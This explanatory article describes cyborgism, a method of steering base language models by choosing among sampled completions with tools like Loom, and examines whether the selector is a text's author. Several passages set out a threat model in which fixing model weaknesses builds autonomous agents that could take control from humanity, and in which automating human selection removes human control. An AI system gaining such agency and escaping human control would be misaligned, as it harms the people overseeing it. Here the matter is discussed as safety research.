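# Cyborgism: steering language models by choosing among their outputs

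## Language models, sampling and the idea of cyborgism

Cyborgism is a proposal for working with large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, in which a model writes text towards a person's goals. The model produces several continuations of a passage, the person keeps one, and the process repeats from there, so the person may write almost nothing. Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus set out the proposal in *Cyborgism* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong. They credit the name to Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture.

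A language model given the same passage twice will usually continue it differently, and cyborgism depends on this.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token may be a short word, a fragment of a longer word or a punctuation mark. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model on which janus learned to work, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it returns that many probabilities, which add up to one. In training, a computer runs the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

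Sampling turns a language model's lists of probabilities into text. A small separate program draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model to get the next list. Suppose the text so far is "The door opened and in walked a" and only three tokens are possible: "man" with probability 0.6, "woman" with 0.3 and "horse" with 0.1. Ten runs from this text will give "man" roughly six times, "woman" three times and "horse" once.

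The sampled token is added to the text, and the probabilities of all later tokens depend on it. After "horse", words that suit a joke or a fable become more likely, and words that suit a detective story become less likely. An unlikely token sampled near the start can change the genre of the rest of the text.

The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from all the text before it:

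P(continuation) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The probability of any particular continuation falls quickly with its length. Even if the model had only two equally likely tokens to choose from at each step, a continuation of 50 tokens (a sentence or two) could come out in 2⁵⁰ ways, more than a thousand trillion. Repeats are therefore rare unless the model is nearly certain of each token. A continuation sampled from a given text is called a completion, and a user can draw as many from the same text as time and money allow.

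Users can adjust how often the sampling program picks less probable tokens by changing a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the program squares the probabilities before rescaling, so the man's chance rises from 0.6 to about 0.78 and the horse's falls from 0.1 to about 0.02. At 2 it takes square roots, and the horse's chance rises to about 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the most probable token every time, so all the completions come out alike and a person has nothing to choose between. Very high temperatures produce gibberish. People who work this way mostly use temperatures between 0.5 and a little above 1.

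A model can also take in only so much text at once. This limit is called its context window, and for GPT-3 it was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. Anything further back has no influence on the next token. Current models have windows hundreds of times larger, so the limit matters much less now. But it shaped janus's method, because janus usually worked on texts too long to fit, and a person had to remember the earlier parts.

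Kees and janus give another reason why long texts wander, which a larger context window does not fix. Each token the model produces becomes evidence about what sort of document this is. If the model gets an answer wrong, the text now looks like one that contains wrong answers, and further mistakes become more likely. A person who discards the bad completion removes that evidence before it can affect later text.

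### Base models and chat-tuned models

The account so far applies to a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Most people have never used one. If someone types "What is the capital of France?" into a base model, it may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because questions like that often come from quizzes. Correct answers are only a small fraction of the ways a document that opens with a question could continue.

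The products that most people know are chat-tuned models, which developers make by training a base model further to answer as a helpful assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate the model's answers and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. A chat-tuned model still generates text by sampling one token at a time, but the further training has changed the probabilities. Kees and janus describe ChatGPT as playing one limited character with a clear bias towards answering in the same sort of way each time. Because of this loss of diversity, janus worked almost entirely with base models.

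The two kinds of model also differ in how they receive a person's words. A chat product divides the text into turns, which separate the user's requests from the model's answers. A base model receives one continuous document with no marks to show which words a person typed and which the model produced earlier, and it treats both the same way when it continues the text. A user can type half a sentence, let the model finish it, delete the last three words and sample again. The finished text may not reveal who wrote which parts.

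### The proposal

janus found out about GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 and began using it through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that was then the only public way to reach the model. By janus's own account, hours a day of this followed for about six months, along with a program, Loom, for handling many completions at once. Kees later wrote most of the essay, and janus added an appendix of personal testimony.

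Kees and janus were criticizing a plan that OpenAI had recently published. The plan relied on language models to do alignment research (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), while people mostly supervised. Kees and janus thought this misjudged what language models are suited to. A base model makes a bad research assistant. It doesn't pursue a consistent goal, it fails to stay coherent over a long document, it can't tell the date unless the text gives it, and its output varies widely in quality. OpenAI treated such traits as bugs to fix.

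Kees and janus thought each fix to a model's weaknesses would supply a missing piece of an autonomous agent, meaning a system that has goals and chooses its own actions to reach them with little human help. They expected that powerful agents would, by default, lead to humanity losing control of its future. On that view, anyone who fixes the weaknesses to get a better assistant is also helping to build a dangerous agent. The fixes would also provide little useful time before that danger, because a model good enough to replace a human researcher would already be close to a dangerous agent.

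Kees and janus argue that work on assistants that are not agents would lead towards agents anyway. Such an assistant could be what the blogger Scott Alexander calls a genie, which carries out an order and then waits for the next, or an oracle, which only answers questions. A genie told to write an angry letter to the coal industry and send it needs nearly every skill an agent needs, and lacks only the longer-term ambition. An oracle has to break a question into parts, keep track of them and keep to the facts. The argument is persuasive about skills but weaker about danger, since a lack of long-term ambition is a large part of what would make a genie safer. Kees and janus explicitly leave aside whether a safe genie or oracle is possible.

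Proponents of cyborgism suggest leaving the base model as it is and having a person provide what it lacks. They class base models as simulators, meaning models that predict how a state will develop, sample one outcome from that prediction, and repeat from the new state. For a language model, the state is the text so far. The same model can continue a general's speech or a pacifist's without having the aims of either.

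Seen this way, some of the faults become useful. A model with no preferences doesn't pull the text back towards them, so a person can take it in any direction. The model can also start afresh on a problem whenever someone replaces its text, which a tired researcher cannot do. The variation in quality matters most for what follows. A company that sells a chatbot to millions has to worry about its worst answers, but a person who picks the best of five completions benefits from variation, because the more the five differ, the better the best is likely to be. Kees and janus therefore reverse the usual roles, describing the model as an erratic genius and the person as the assistant who keeps it on task.

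Kees and janus compare prompting a base model to rolling a ball over uneven ground. The ball always obeys physics, but the further it rolls, the harder it is to predict where it will end up. A person who samples only a paragraph, chooses among the results, and samples again is making many short rolls, which is what they mean when they say that only the human steers.

Proponents of cyborgism admit that the division of labour between person and model would be hard to keep up. An engineer who wants a missile to hit its target more often can improve its shape or its launcher, but wind and vibration limit its accuracy until the engineer adds an onboard computer to correct the course. The missile has then begun to do its own aiming. Making a system more useful similarly tends to give it more agency. People would also be tempted to record the choices a person makes among completions and train a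 model to make them instead, which would save a great deal of labour but remove the human control that was supposed to make the arrangement safe.

### What became of it

Kees and janus wanted cyborgism to speed up alignment research without equally speeding up research that makes AI more powerful. They considered this the weakest part of their case, since a tool that helps one kind of researcher think will probably help the other. They also admitted that cyborgism might not work, and called much of their evidence "anecdotal".

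The most detailed evidence on whether steering a model helps research is in the appendix. janus had used GPT-3 to draft forum posts from outlines, stage arguments with simulated alignment researchers and explore new concepts, but reported that it had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research. janus attributed this to GPT-3's weakness and the difficulty of the research, but claimed large indirect benefits. Long hours with the model had led janus to write in 2020 about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to spell out its reasoning step by step, two years before it became widely known. That is a real advantage, but it came from studying the model closely, so it gives little reason to think that a researcher who steers a base model will do better research on other subjects.

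Readers who commented on the essay raised a structural objection, which borrows Amdahl's law from computer science. If a model can take over a share p of the work, and does that share instantly, the most the whole job can speed up is

S = 1 / (1 − p)

Delegating half of a job to a model makes the job go at most twice as fast, and delegating 90 percent makes it go at most ten times as fast. In cyborgism, somebody has to read the completions and choose among them, and a faster model doesn't shorten that part. One commenter doubted that research would speed up by even 50 percent. An agent that works unsupervised doesn't have this limit. The objection seems right about how fast a person can work this way, but it has no bearing on how much control the person has.

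Research has since gone largely towards agents. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of its model Claude devised and ran their own experiments on how a weak model can train a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap between the two models, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers, though Anthropic had picked the problem because it suits automation unusually well. People still have a role in research. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) argues for systems that do research jointly with humans, and outside evaluators who studied Anthropic's own research for 11 weeks found humans still in control of it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). But the AI in both cases is a research partner or assistant, which is very different from the aimless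 base model that Kees and janus had in mind.

Cyborgism has not become the standard way to do alignment research. But janus came away from those months with GPT-3 convinced that it was possible to "steer the text anywhere I wished without having to write a word", and that could be true even if no research ever came of it. It could also be an illusion, which someone might easily form after spending hundreds of hours picking out the passages that seemed most meaningful. How precisely can a person steer a text by choosing among completions? And who is the author if the model produced every word and the person made every choice?

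## How steering by selection works in practice

janus worked out steering by selection over several months of playing with GPT-3 in AI Dungeon, largely by running into the limits of the game's buttons.

### From the retry button to Loom

In AI Dungeon, a player typed an action, the model described what happened next, and the player typed again. janus soon dropped this pattern and let the model write with few interruptions. By janus's account in *Cyborgism*, the early results were chaotic, and simulations of historical periods slid into surrealism, science fiction and psychological horror. The personalities of the historical figures held up surprisingly well, partly because janus replaced, cut short or edited any completion that damaged them.

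AI Dungeon's retry button replaced the last completion with a new one, which took about 15 seconds. janus learned that the first completion was usually far below GPT-3's best, and that enough retries would produce something much better. Often several completions of the same text seemed worth continuing, but AI Dungeon had no way to keep more than one. janus saved the alternatives in linked Google Docs, which multiplied too fast, and then copied them into a tree in a diagramming app. To go back to an old branch, janus had to collect its text from several places and paste it together.

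janus's next step was a home-made web app that controlled many AI Dungeon games at once through automated browsers. It showed up to a dozen completions of the same text together and let janus edit the whole document freely. The writing improved so sharply that janus almost believed AI Dungeon had switched to a more powerful model, or that the model was learning from the sessions. Neither was true. janus measured nothing, so the size of the improvement is one user's impression, but a larger choice at every step is a plausible cause.

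The name Loom came from one of these stories. A character interrupted a fight scene to explain that a "Loom of Time" was weaving reality by pruning the branches of a tree. janus copied the story at that point and steered another character into asking about the Loom. One of the resulting branches contained an operating manual for the device, including a description of its interface. janus had selected only for some revelation that resembled the problem of handling so many branches, and had not planned or expected a manual. janus later built Loom as a working program after getting direct access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API.

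Loom stores a text as a tree of nodes, each holding a passage. Socketteer's *loom*, the public repository of the program's code, lists two views of the tree. One shows a single branch as continuous text, and the other shows the tree itself, whose parts a user can expand, collapse and rearrange. One keypress generates several continuations of the current node. A user can also split a node, merge it with its neighbour, bookmark it, or save an edited version next to the original.

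### The procedure

janus calls the core of the method "manual iterative rejection sampling". The model samples several completions, a person rejects all but one, and the two of them do this again and again. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Start from a text, which may be a few typed lines or a passage from an earlier session.
2. Generate N completions of it. janus doesn't fix N beforehand but continues until one completion is good enough. That usually takes fewer than five and occasionally more than a hundred.
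3. Choose one completion to continue. Loom keeps the rest as branches, in case they prove useful later.
4. Choose the point in that completion where the next branching will happen, and cut everything after it. The point is usually no more than a paragraph away.
5. Type a few words at the cut if they are needed, such as a single word or the first half of a sentence. Often this step is empty.
6. Generate again from the end of the kept text.

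The cut in step 4 matters nearly as much as the choice in step 3. Completions are rarely good throughout, and cutting lets a person keep an excellent sentence and drop the weak ones after it. Where the person cuts also determines how often they choose. Someone who cuts after every sentence makes perhaps five times as many choices per page as someone who cuts after every paragraph, but also has to read five times as many sets of completions.

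janus gives two main reasons for typing so little. Selection and small interventions were precise enough on their own, and janus often worked in styles that were hard to write without spoiling them. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), a practical guide that grew out of a research programme on cyborgism, puts the second point more generally. People give away all sorts of information through their word choice and rhythm without noticing, and the model continues from that too. A clumsy typed sentence tends to produce a clumsier next paragraph.

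The guide also advises changing the number of completions (N) as the text grows. Its contributors generated five to ten near the start, where variety is most useful, and fewer than three a few levels into the tree. If a promising thread got stuck in a dull stretch, they raised the temperature or asked for more completions. Cost pushed them towards fewer and longer completions, because each request made the model process the whole text again. But longer completions take more time to read and leave the person with fewer decisions per page.

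### An invented session

This example session is invented, and its completions are shorter than real ones would be. Suppose someone wants a ghost story in which the ghost turns out to be kind, but has decided not to type anything about ghosts. They type one sentence: "The keeper had not written in the log for eleven days." The model returns four completions.

- A: "A storm had taken the roof off the oil store, and there had been no time for anything but buckets."
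- B: "When he opened it on the twelfth there were eleven new entries, all of them about the weather. Then he remembered that his brother had come to stay."
- C: "Nobody ashore would read it, he told himself, and nobody ever had."
- D: "The keeper had not written in the log for eleven days. The keeper had not written in the log for"

D has fallen into a loop, a common fault of base models. A and C are decent openings to other stories. The person keeps the first sentence of B and cuts the second, because the brother explains away the mystery. The model now continues from the two remaining sentences.

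- A: "The handwriting was his own, only neater."
- B: "He rang the harbour office and demanded to know who had been on the rock."
- C: "They were wrong, too. It had not rained on Tuesday."
- D: "The first said: wind south-west, light, keeper asleep."

All four completions are about the strange entries, and the storm and the oil store no longer appear. A leads towards a story about madness, B towards an intruder, and C towards comedy. The person chooses D, because someone who watches the keeper sleep could be threatening or kind, and types "The last said:" after it.

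- A: "wind north, rising, keeper will not wake."
- B: "fog. Have lit the lamp for him again."
- C: "fog, fog, fog, fog, fog, fog"
- D: "see page 40 for the tides."

The person chooses B, and the finished text reads: "The keeper had not written in the log for eleven days. When he opened it on the twelfth there were eleven new entries, all of them about the weather. The first said: wind south-west, light, keeper asleep. The last said: fog. Have lit the lamp for him again."

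The person typed 14 of the passage's 48 words and ended up with the kind ghost, along with a lamp they had never thought of. The example is convenient because every set of completions contained something usable. In a real session, all four completions might have been threatening or dull, and the person would have had to generate more, go back to an earlier branch, or type something themselves.

Real sessions repeat these steps on a much larger scale. janus reports a single tree of about 10,000 pages, whose longest branch is about 300 pages, or about 3 percent of the text. If janus chose once a paragraph and a page holds three or four paragraphs, that branch took roughly a thousand choices.

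Anyone shown a passage from such a tree sees none of what janus rejected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, Scott Alexander quoted a story of janus's whose characters seem to come close to realizing that a language model is writing them. He called the result a "rigged demo" because janus had spent a long time choosing among completions and then picked a favourite, and Alexander had quoted the best parts of it.

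### Choosing for quality and choosing for direction

The person steering the lighthouse story chose sometimes for quality and sometimes for direction. They rejected "fog, fog, fog" because it was badly written, as almost any reader would have. They preferred the lit lamp to the keeper who will not wake only because they wanted a kind ghost. Those two lines are about equally well written, and nothing in the text so far made either one correct.

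janus insists that curation does both jobs. Choosing can push a text towards any property that varies from one completion to the next, including its accuracy, its tone, and which of several possible events takes place. This goes beyond the familiar idea of asking a chatbot for five slogans and using the best one. The limit is in the word "varies". If every completion has the keeper going mad, no amount of choosing among them will produce a kind ghost.

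Selecting for both quality and direction also takes more completions than selecting for either alone. If one completion in four is well written and one in four goes in the right direction, and the two are independent, only one in sixteen will meet both criteria. This helps explain why N can rise from under five to over a hundred. It also fits janus's remark that it was possible to constrain any feature of the text but only so many at once. Someone who wants a kind ghost, a Scottish keeper and short sentences all in the next paragraph will need to generate many completions, and would find it much easier to introduce these features one after another.

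Steering is often less deliberate than the lighthouse example suggests, because the imaginary author in that example knew the destination beforehand. janus used GPT-3 mainly for open-ended exploration and almost always expected a text's purpose to change along the way. For example, janus wanted some sort of revelation and recognized the Loom manual as a good one when it appeared. To "steer the text anywhere I wished" partly means forming wishes in response to what the model produces. This is still a kind of control, but it is weaker than reaching a destination chosen in advance.

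### Why choices compound

The completion a person keeps becomes part of the text from which the model predicts everything that follows, so similar text becomes more likely. After the person kept the eleven entries, the model continued writing about them without being told to. The next four completions therefore all continued a mystery, and the person could use the second choice to decide what kind of mystery it was.

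*The Compleat Cybornaut* states that "pruning is implicit conditioning". A base model receives only the kept text, with no record of the rejected completions and no signal that anyone made a choice. Nothing inside the model changes, so janus was wrong to suspect that it was learning. But its predictions do change, because they now depend on a text full of janus's choices. If janus chooses beautiful prose ten times, the text contains ten beautiful passages, and the most probable continuation is another one.

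Unwanted features accumulate in the same way. Astral Codex Ten gives an example from janus in which a model writing a story set in the Victorian era mistakenly gives a character a mobile phone. The model then has to continue a text in which Victorians own mobile phones, and the most likely explanation for such a text is that it's a dream sequence or science fiction. So the characters begin to discuss whether their world is real. Each step is a reasonable prediction from the text before it, but after a page the text is no longer a historical story. A person can prevent this by rejecting the completion that introduces the phone, whereas a page later they would have to steer against everything the model had built on the mistake.

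Some drift happens even without a clear mistake. The guide's contributors noticed that generated text tends to move away from the tone of the typed opening, and that the difference grows as the model continues from more of its own output. This does less harm in fiction, where an odd turn can pass for the author's intention and may even improve the work, than in a scientific paper, where one false claim makes more of them likely. This restricts the method. The most impressive results that janus describes are imaginative writing.

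Compounding also applies to features of a passage that the person didn't choose it for. The person who chose "wind south-west, light, keeper asleep" for its ambiguity also accepted its clipped, nautical style, and later completions copied that style. A text with thousands of words selected this way will have many features that nobody chose on purpose.

### Where to branch

A program that automatically grows a tree of completions needs a rule for where to put the forks. The simplest is to branch at fixed intervals, say every 50 tokens, but some of those forks are useless. After "Once upon a", a model gives nearly all its probability to "time", so several samples of the next token will be the same. At other points, the probability is spread over dozens of words that lead to different stories.

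*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes language models as generators of a "multiverse", meaning that one text has many possible futures and each run of the model follows one of them. Reynolds and McDonell built and tested a writing interface for GPT-3 based on this idea, with one view for exploring the tree of possible continuations and another for reading a single path through it. They also proposed adaptive branching, which puts forks where the probability is spread over many tokens.

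A fork from June 2026 shows a model's probability spread across many possible next words. *First Cloth* (2026) records the first text made with coloom, a program in which people and several models can write in the same tree. A person typed "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine," and the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 continued it twice. The most probable next word was "working", at only about 15 percent, followed by "and" at 9, "weaving" at 6, "the" at about 4 and "their" at 3. Nearly two-thirds of the probability lay with less likely words.

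One of the two completions began with "working" and became a romance between a woman called Becky and the machine. The other began with "as", which had a probability of about 2 percent, and told of a boy whose loom grows into a computer while an old woman becomes more and more distant. The first word doesn't explain all of the difference. Two completions that both began with "working" would also have diverged before long, because the program draws every later token at random too. But a fork at this point gives a person a real choice, unlike a fork after "Once upon a".

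Loom lets a person do something similar by hand. A user can select a token, step through its alternatives, and apply one. Loom can also colour each token by how probable it was, which makes the uncertain places easy to find.

Adaptive branching can miss the points that matter to a person with a particular aim, because the model may not be uncertain there. Suppose a model is 95 percent sure that the detective opens the cellar door, but the writer wants her to walk away. An adaptive program would not branch there, even though this is the most important moment in the chapter for the writer. janus avoids this problem by choosing branch points intentionally, but has to read closely enough to notice these moments.

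### Why editing matters to people who hardly edit

Being able to edit a text may keep people involved in shaping it, even if they seldom edit. Ocampo, Bown and Grace (2025), in *Beyond chat*, asked 23 visitors to a museum event in Sydney to write a very short science fiction story with GPT-3.5. Twelve had only a chat window, and the other eleven also had a text editor where both they and the model could change the text. The chat-only group agreed more strongly that the AI had done most of the work, and they tended to describe their own role as supplying ideas and instructions. One compared it to giving somebody the recipe for a cake and letting them bake it. The differences were not statistically significant in such a small group, so the study is weak support for the idea that editing keeps people involved. It also doesn't test selection, because nobody was choosing among several completions.

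Although janus typed very little, janus steered actively and used programs that allowed any word to be changed at any time. Cutting a completion mid-sentence is an edit, and so is adding an occasional half-sentence when the text gets stuck. Without these edits, a person can only accept or reject whole blocks of text, roughly like an AI Dungeon player who had only the retry button. Most of the steering may come from selection, but it still depends on being able to edit when selection fails.

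### The tools of 2025 and 2026

Loom is still experimental, and socketteer warns that it is unstable and poorly documented. In 2023 *The Compleat Cybornaut* listed several similar programs and predicted that users would converge on one open successor. Instead, people have kept building new programs for different purposes.

The version closest to the original Loom runs inside the note-taking program Obsidian. Its documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *loom(sidian)*, describes it as an easier and more extensible Loom for exploring base models. *logitloom* (2025) runs in a web browser and shows, token by token, the tree of words that a model might produce next. It accepts both base models and models trained to follow instructions. An unrelated app, also called *Loom*, lets users branch conversations with nearly 300 models, compare several continuations, and continue from any or all of them.

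coloom is the most unusual of the group. According to *First Cloth*, Anthropic's Claude built the part that runs behind the interface in a day, from a plan that its human developer had drawn up with another version of Claude. The first tree contained one passage by a person, two by the GPT-4 base model and a closing line by Claude. The program saves a record of who or what produced each passage, together with the probabilities of the tokens. Such a record would make it far easier to check a claim about who contributed what.

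Ordinary chat products offer a simpler form of branching. In September 2025 ChatGPT gained a command called "Branch in new chat", which starts a separate conversation from any chosen message, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Users could also ask for a new answer or edit an old message, then switch between the versions with arrows. In 2026 switching became less dependable for some users. *Urgent regression* (2026), posted on OpenAI's forum in August, reports that the arrows disappeared when the page reloaded. *Restore the Ability to Use Version Arrows in ChatGPT* complains that continuing from another version now means opening a new chat. A reply to a similar complaint, *Why did ChatGPT make editing worse?*, suggested that OpenAI was testing the changes on only some of its users.

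Even with the arrows, choosing in a chat product is much coarser than choosing in Loom. A branch begins at a message, so the user can't keep the first half of an answer and ask for four new endings. New versions usually arrive one at a time, as they did when janus pressed retry in 2020. The model is also chat-tuned, so retrying may produce much the same answer in slightly different words.

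## The case that the person who selects is the author

janus claims most of the credit for an essay that contains almost none of janus's own words. *Language Ex Machina*, which janus posted on LessWrong, came from code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model of the GPT-3.5 generation. It is the best example for the view that the selector is the author, because janus explained both how the text came about and what janus was looking for in it.

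### An essay grown from a heading

janus typed a heading, "Natural Language as Executable Code", and after it the symbol that marks a quotation in plain-text formatting. The model generated the rest while janus chose among completions on Loom, with occasional small interventions and edits. The quotation symbol took effect at once, since the essay opens with epigraphs under the names of well-known writers, some of them apparently invented.

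The essay proposes a machine called Echo that reads and writes by predicting the next word. It compares sampling one word to a quantum measurement settling on one outcome. Later the prose becomes much wilder. A figure called "(analyst)" begins to explain how the text was made, somebody has left a note to add dialogues, and an appendix retells the Tower of Babel story.

janus made the essay about a year before posting it, and wanted to reach a region of possible text that held certain concepts. janus had never met these concepts in writing but felt sure they could be found, because they were coherent. Every passage was let in "intentionally with something like a destination in mind". A passage had to make some kind of sense and reveal something, partly because a weak one would have spoiled whatever the model generated next.

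One reader who loved the essay argued that a human still seemed to be the main source of its art. On this reader's view, creative thought consists of making conjectures and criticizing them. A person had supplied all the criticism, by deciding which completions deserved to continue, and had also picked the subject. janus agreed: "The content of this essay is very much due to me". Most of the ideas were janus's own, "or too like mine to have been an accident", although janus had never told the model about them. janus then recommended the appendix of *Cyborgism* for the method and for "the miraculous precision of effects possible through selection alone". (Other readers denied that the essay had any content to take credit for, and janus's own introduction refers to the model as the author.)

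Readers get their picture of an analyst choosing passages for relevance from the essay itself, so the model generated that picture. In the same passage, the analyst edits heavily and splices in a monologue, whereas janus mentions only small edits. The essay is therefore not evidence of how it was made, and janus's account outside it is the only usable one.

### The argument in steps

janus's comment contains a short argument:

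1. The text expresses ideas that janus already had.
2. Nobody gave the model those ideas.
3. So close a match is too unlikely to be luck.
4. Therefore the ideas entered the text through janus's choices.

The case for authorship also assumes that the author of a text is whoever its ideas came from. Many people would dispute this. A politician may supply every idea in a ghostwritten memoir, and many readers would still say that the ghostwriter wrote it.

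Choosing could put an idea into an essay, much as it put the kind ghost into the lighthouse story. Suppose janus thinks that sampling a word resembles a quantum measurement, and the essay has just reached the subject of chance. The model generates five completions, which compare chance in language to dice, the weather, dreams, bad translation and quantum physics, respectively. If janus keeps the last one, the idea is in the essay because janus recognized it, even though janus never typed the word "quantum".

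Recognizing a sentence that expresses an idea is also much easier than writing one. Someone can struggle for weeks to express a half-clear thought and then know within seconds that a sentence has captured it. If selection works as janus describes, it lets people write by recognizing the right words when they can't come up with them.

### Whether the text matches janus's ideas

Readers can check part of the match themselves. In a footnote to *Cyborgism*, Kees and janus compare the way a model extends a text to the time evolution operator, the mathematical rule that carries a quantum system from one moment to the next. The generated essay spends a whole section on the same comparison, which is a fairly specific idea for the two texts to share.

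The dates weaken this evidence, because janus generated the essay before publishing on these subjects in *Simulators* and later in *Cyborgism*. janus says that working through the essay's tree helped to "form, crystalize, and articulate" many of the ideas central to *Simulators*. If an idea was vague beforehand and took shape while janus was reading completions, then some of the later resemblance arose because janus came to agree with the text. A person who reads five versions of a hazy thought and keeps the most striking one can easily misremember having had exactly that thought all along.

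janus did separate at least one idea from the rest. The essay uses the phrase "quantum poetics" for a claim about physics, which janus read as saying that much of the world's complexity comes from random detail added at every quantum measurement. janus had thought this about sampling from GPT but never about physics, and called it the most novel concept the essay had introduced. (janus later found it in *Programming the Universe*, a book by the physicist Seth Lloyd.) This makes janus a more believable witness, since someone bent on taking credit would hardly volunteer it. But it also shows that selection can let in a good idea the selector didn't have. janus must have seen that it was good, and a journal editor who accepts a brilliant article has seen as much.

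The essay's style is a further problem. The prose is full of metaphor and contains few claims that could be wrong. A reader with a theory of language models will find that theory in many of its sentences, and a reader with a different theory might find theirs just as easily. A match with a precise statement would be much stronger evidence.

### Whether the model already had them

The heading "Natural Language as Executable Code" nearly states a thesis. Almost any continuation will treat language as something a machine can run, so janus gave the model that idea. The heading doesn't suggest quantum physics or simulated worlds. The small interventions might have introduced those subjects, since one well-placed word can be enough, but the published essay doesn't mark which words janus typed.

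Some of the ideas could also have come from the training data. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists June 2021 as the end of code-davinci-002's training data. Reynolds and McDonell had published one of the essay's central ideas four months before that, in February 2021, when they compared language-model sampling to quantum branching. A post on janus's own blog makes the same comparison, likening language models to the laws behind a universe that splits into many branches, according to *Link to Language models are multiverse generators*, a recommendation on LessWrong.

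This means that the absence of an instruction from janus proves little. A model trained on a large part of the web already has some version of most ideas that people have published, and a heading about language and machines makes some of them more likely to appear in its output. This doesn't show that the model had learned the idea from either place. It also doesn't show that the quantum comparison was among the concepts janus was after, since janus was looking for things never seen in writing and didn't list them.

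janus's reason for expecting to find the concepts makes this worse. janus took them to be coherent "and thus inevitable". If they really are inevitable, a capable model that starts from that heading might arrive at them whoever is choosing. janus could answer that an idea may be certain to exist somewhere among all possible continuations and still be very rare in any handful of them. That is a good answer, but it turns the dispute into a question about how rare the ideas were, and janus gives no figures.

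### Whether the model guessed them

A base model can also work out a good deal about a writer from a text. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus reports a test of the base version of GPT-4. Given only the text of comments by gwern, a prolific pseudonymous writer on AI, the model gave gwern about a 92 percent probability of being the author. For comments by the AI researcher Beth Barnes, it gave Barnes about 6 percent. Jacob Pfau replied that gwern was an especially easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong. Pfau had earlier tested GPT-3 on new tweets from accounts with over 10,000 followers, and estimated its accuracy at about 10 percent after roughly correcting for tweets that gave away the name.

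Naming a famous commenter is a different task from guessing what an obscure one privately thinks, and code-davinci-002 is older than gpt-4-base. But opinions come in clusters, so someone who describes language as code and sampling as measurement probably holds several other views that a model could predict. After janus had kept enough passages, the model might have produced janus's remaining ideas without janus having to look for them.

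That would only partly undermine janus's claim. The model would be inferring from passages that janus had kept, so janus's choices would still help cause whatever it inferred. But the precision would come largely from the model's inference. For example, janus might keep two ideas out of many and then find a third in every completion, with no chance to choose it or reject it.

The rejected completions could help separate these explanations. If an idea appeared in only one completion out of fifty and janus rejected the others to get it, then selection put it into the essay. But if it appeared in forty, the essay was likely to include it anyway, whether because of the heading, the training data or the passages janus had already kept. Loom saves rejected branches by default, so much of this evidence may once have existed on janus's computer.

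### The missing comparison

janus describes no comparison run, and a fairly cheap one would have told us a lot. janus would first write down the ideas the essay was supposed to reach and give the list to somebody else. The same model would then produce several essays from the same heading, with the same number of completions at every step. janus would choose the completions for one essay, a person with quite different views would choose for another, and dice would choose for the rest. Judges who didn't know which essay was which would score each of them against the list.

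If selecting by dice worked as well as selection by janus, the ideas must have come from the heading or the model. If both human selectors did equally well and better than the dice, selection would matter, but janus's particular ideas would not, because any interested reader would have picked the same passages. The results would support the claim that the content is due to janus only if janus's essay did clearly better than the others. The list would also guard against hindsight, since it would exist before the text did.

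Without such a test, the only evidence is the account of the person who had the aim, made the choices and judged the result. janus is in some respects a good source, with hundreds of hours of practice and a habit of reporting awkward details. For example, janus was certain that the Loom manual from the early AI Dungeon story could not have appeared without janus's selection, yet also felt that the system had given back "so much more than I put in".

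The choices janus made very likely shaped *Language Ex Machina*, since they determined which of many possible essays exists. Most of the ideas were plausibly janus's. The claim of "miraculous precision" is much harder to accept on this evidence. Precision is how often someone hits a target announced in advance, but there is only one essay here, and janus described the target after reaching it.

### Preferences at the critical points

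Kees and janus give another argument that the selector is the author, one that doesn't depend on how any particular essay turned out. *Cyborgism* describes thinking as a journey through a landscape, made up of many small mental movements. Some come from what the thinker wants, and others from how the mind is built. On this view, a system counts as an agent when its preferences affect the path at critical points. One nudge has little effect, but a long series of nudges in the same direction determines where the journey ends.

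When someone writes to complain about a broken kettle, grammar and habit determine most of the words. The wish for a refund guides a few decisions, such as whether to mention the receipt or threaten legal action, and gives them a single purpose. We would still say that the person, not habit, wrote the letter.

Kees and janus think a base model treats the text it is generating as though it already existed, and only predicts it. The model may work ahead on later words, but only to predict them better. It never makes a less accurate prediction to bring about an ending it prefers. When a person and a base model produce a text together, only the person's preferences coordinate the whole. On this view, it doesn't matter that the model generated 99 percent of the words, because the person chose the direction wherever the text could have gone another way.

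The argument was about control over thinking, which is slightly different from authorship, but it is a strong reply to anyone who wants to settle authorship by counting words. It also explains why a selector with a steady aim has a better claim to authorship than one who keeps whatever sounds nice, since random or whimsical choices don't build toward anything.

One reader of the essay, though enthusiastic about cyborgism, objected that "The human is doing the steering" is false as an unqualified claim. Some of the steering happens in the model's own contributions, because the model has absorbed human values from its training text and the characters it simulates sometimes pursue goals. A clear example is the narrator of *Language Ex Machina*, who announces a wish to make the words on the page describe a program as they unfold and returns to that project repeatedly. The base model may have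 no desires, but once such a narrator is in the text, many later predictions lean in the same direction, which is very close to what Kees and janus say preferences do.

janus could have cut the narrator and didn't, so janus had at least a veto over where the narrator took the essay. A veto used consistently is a real form of direction. It is also compatible with someone else having proposed the direction, and the critical-points argument doesn't tell us how to divide the credit in that case. Another reader thought the most basic difficulty was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person has kept control of such a partnership. Kees and janus largely concede this. They list the formalizing of intuitions about agency as work still to do, and warn that people may build systems in which the human isn't the source of agency after all.

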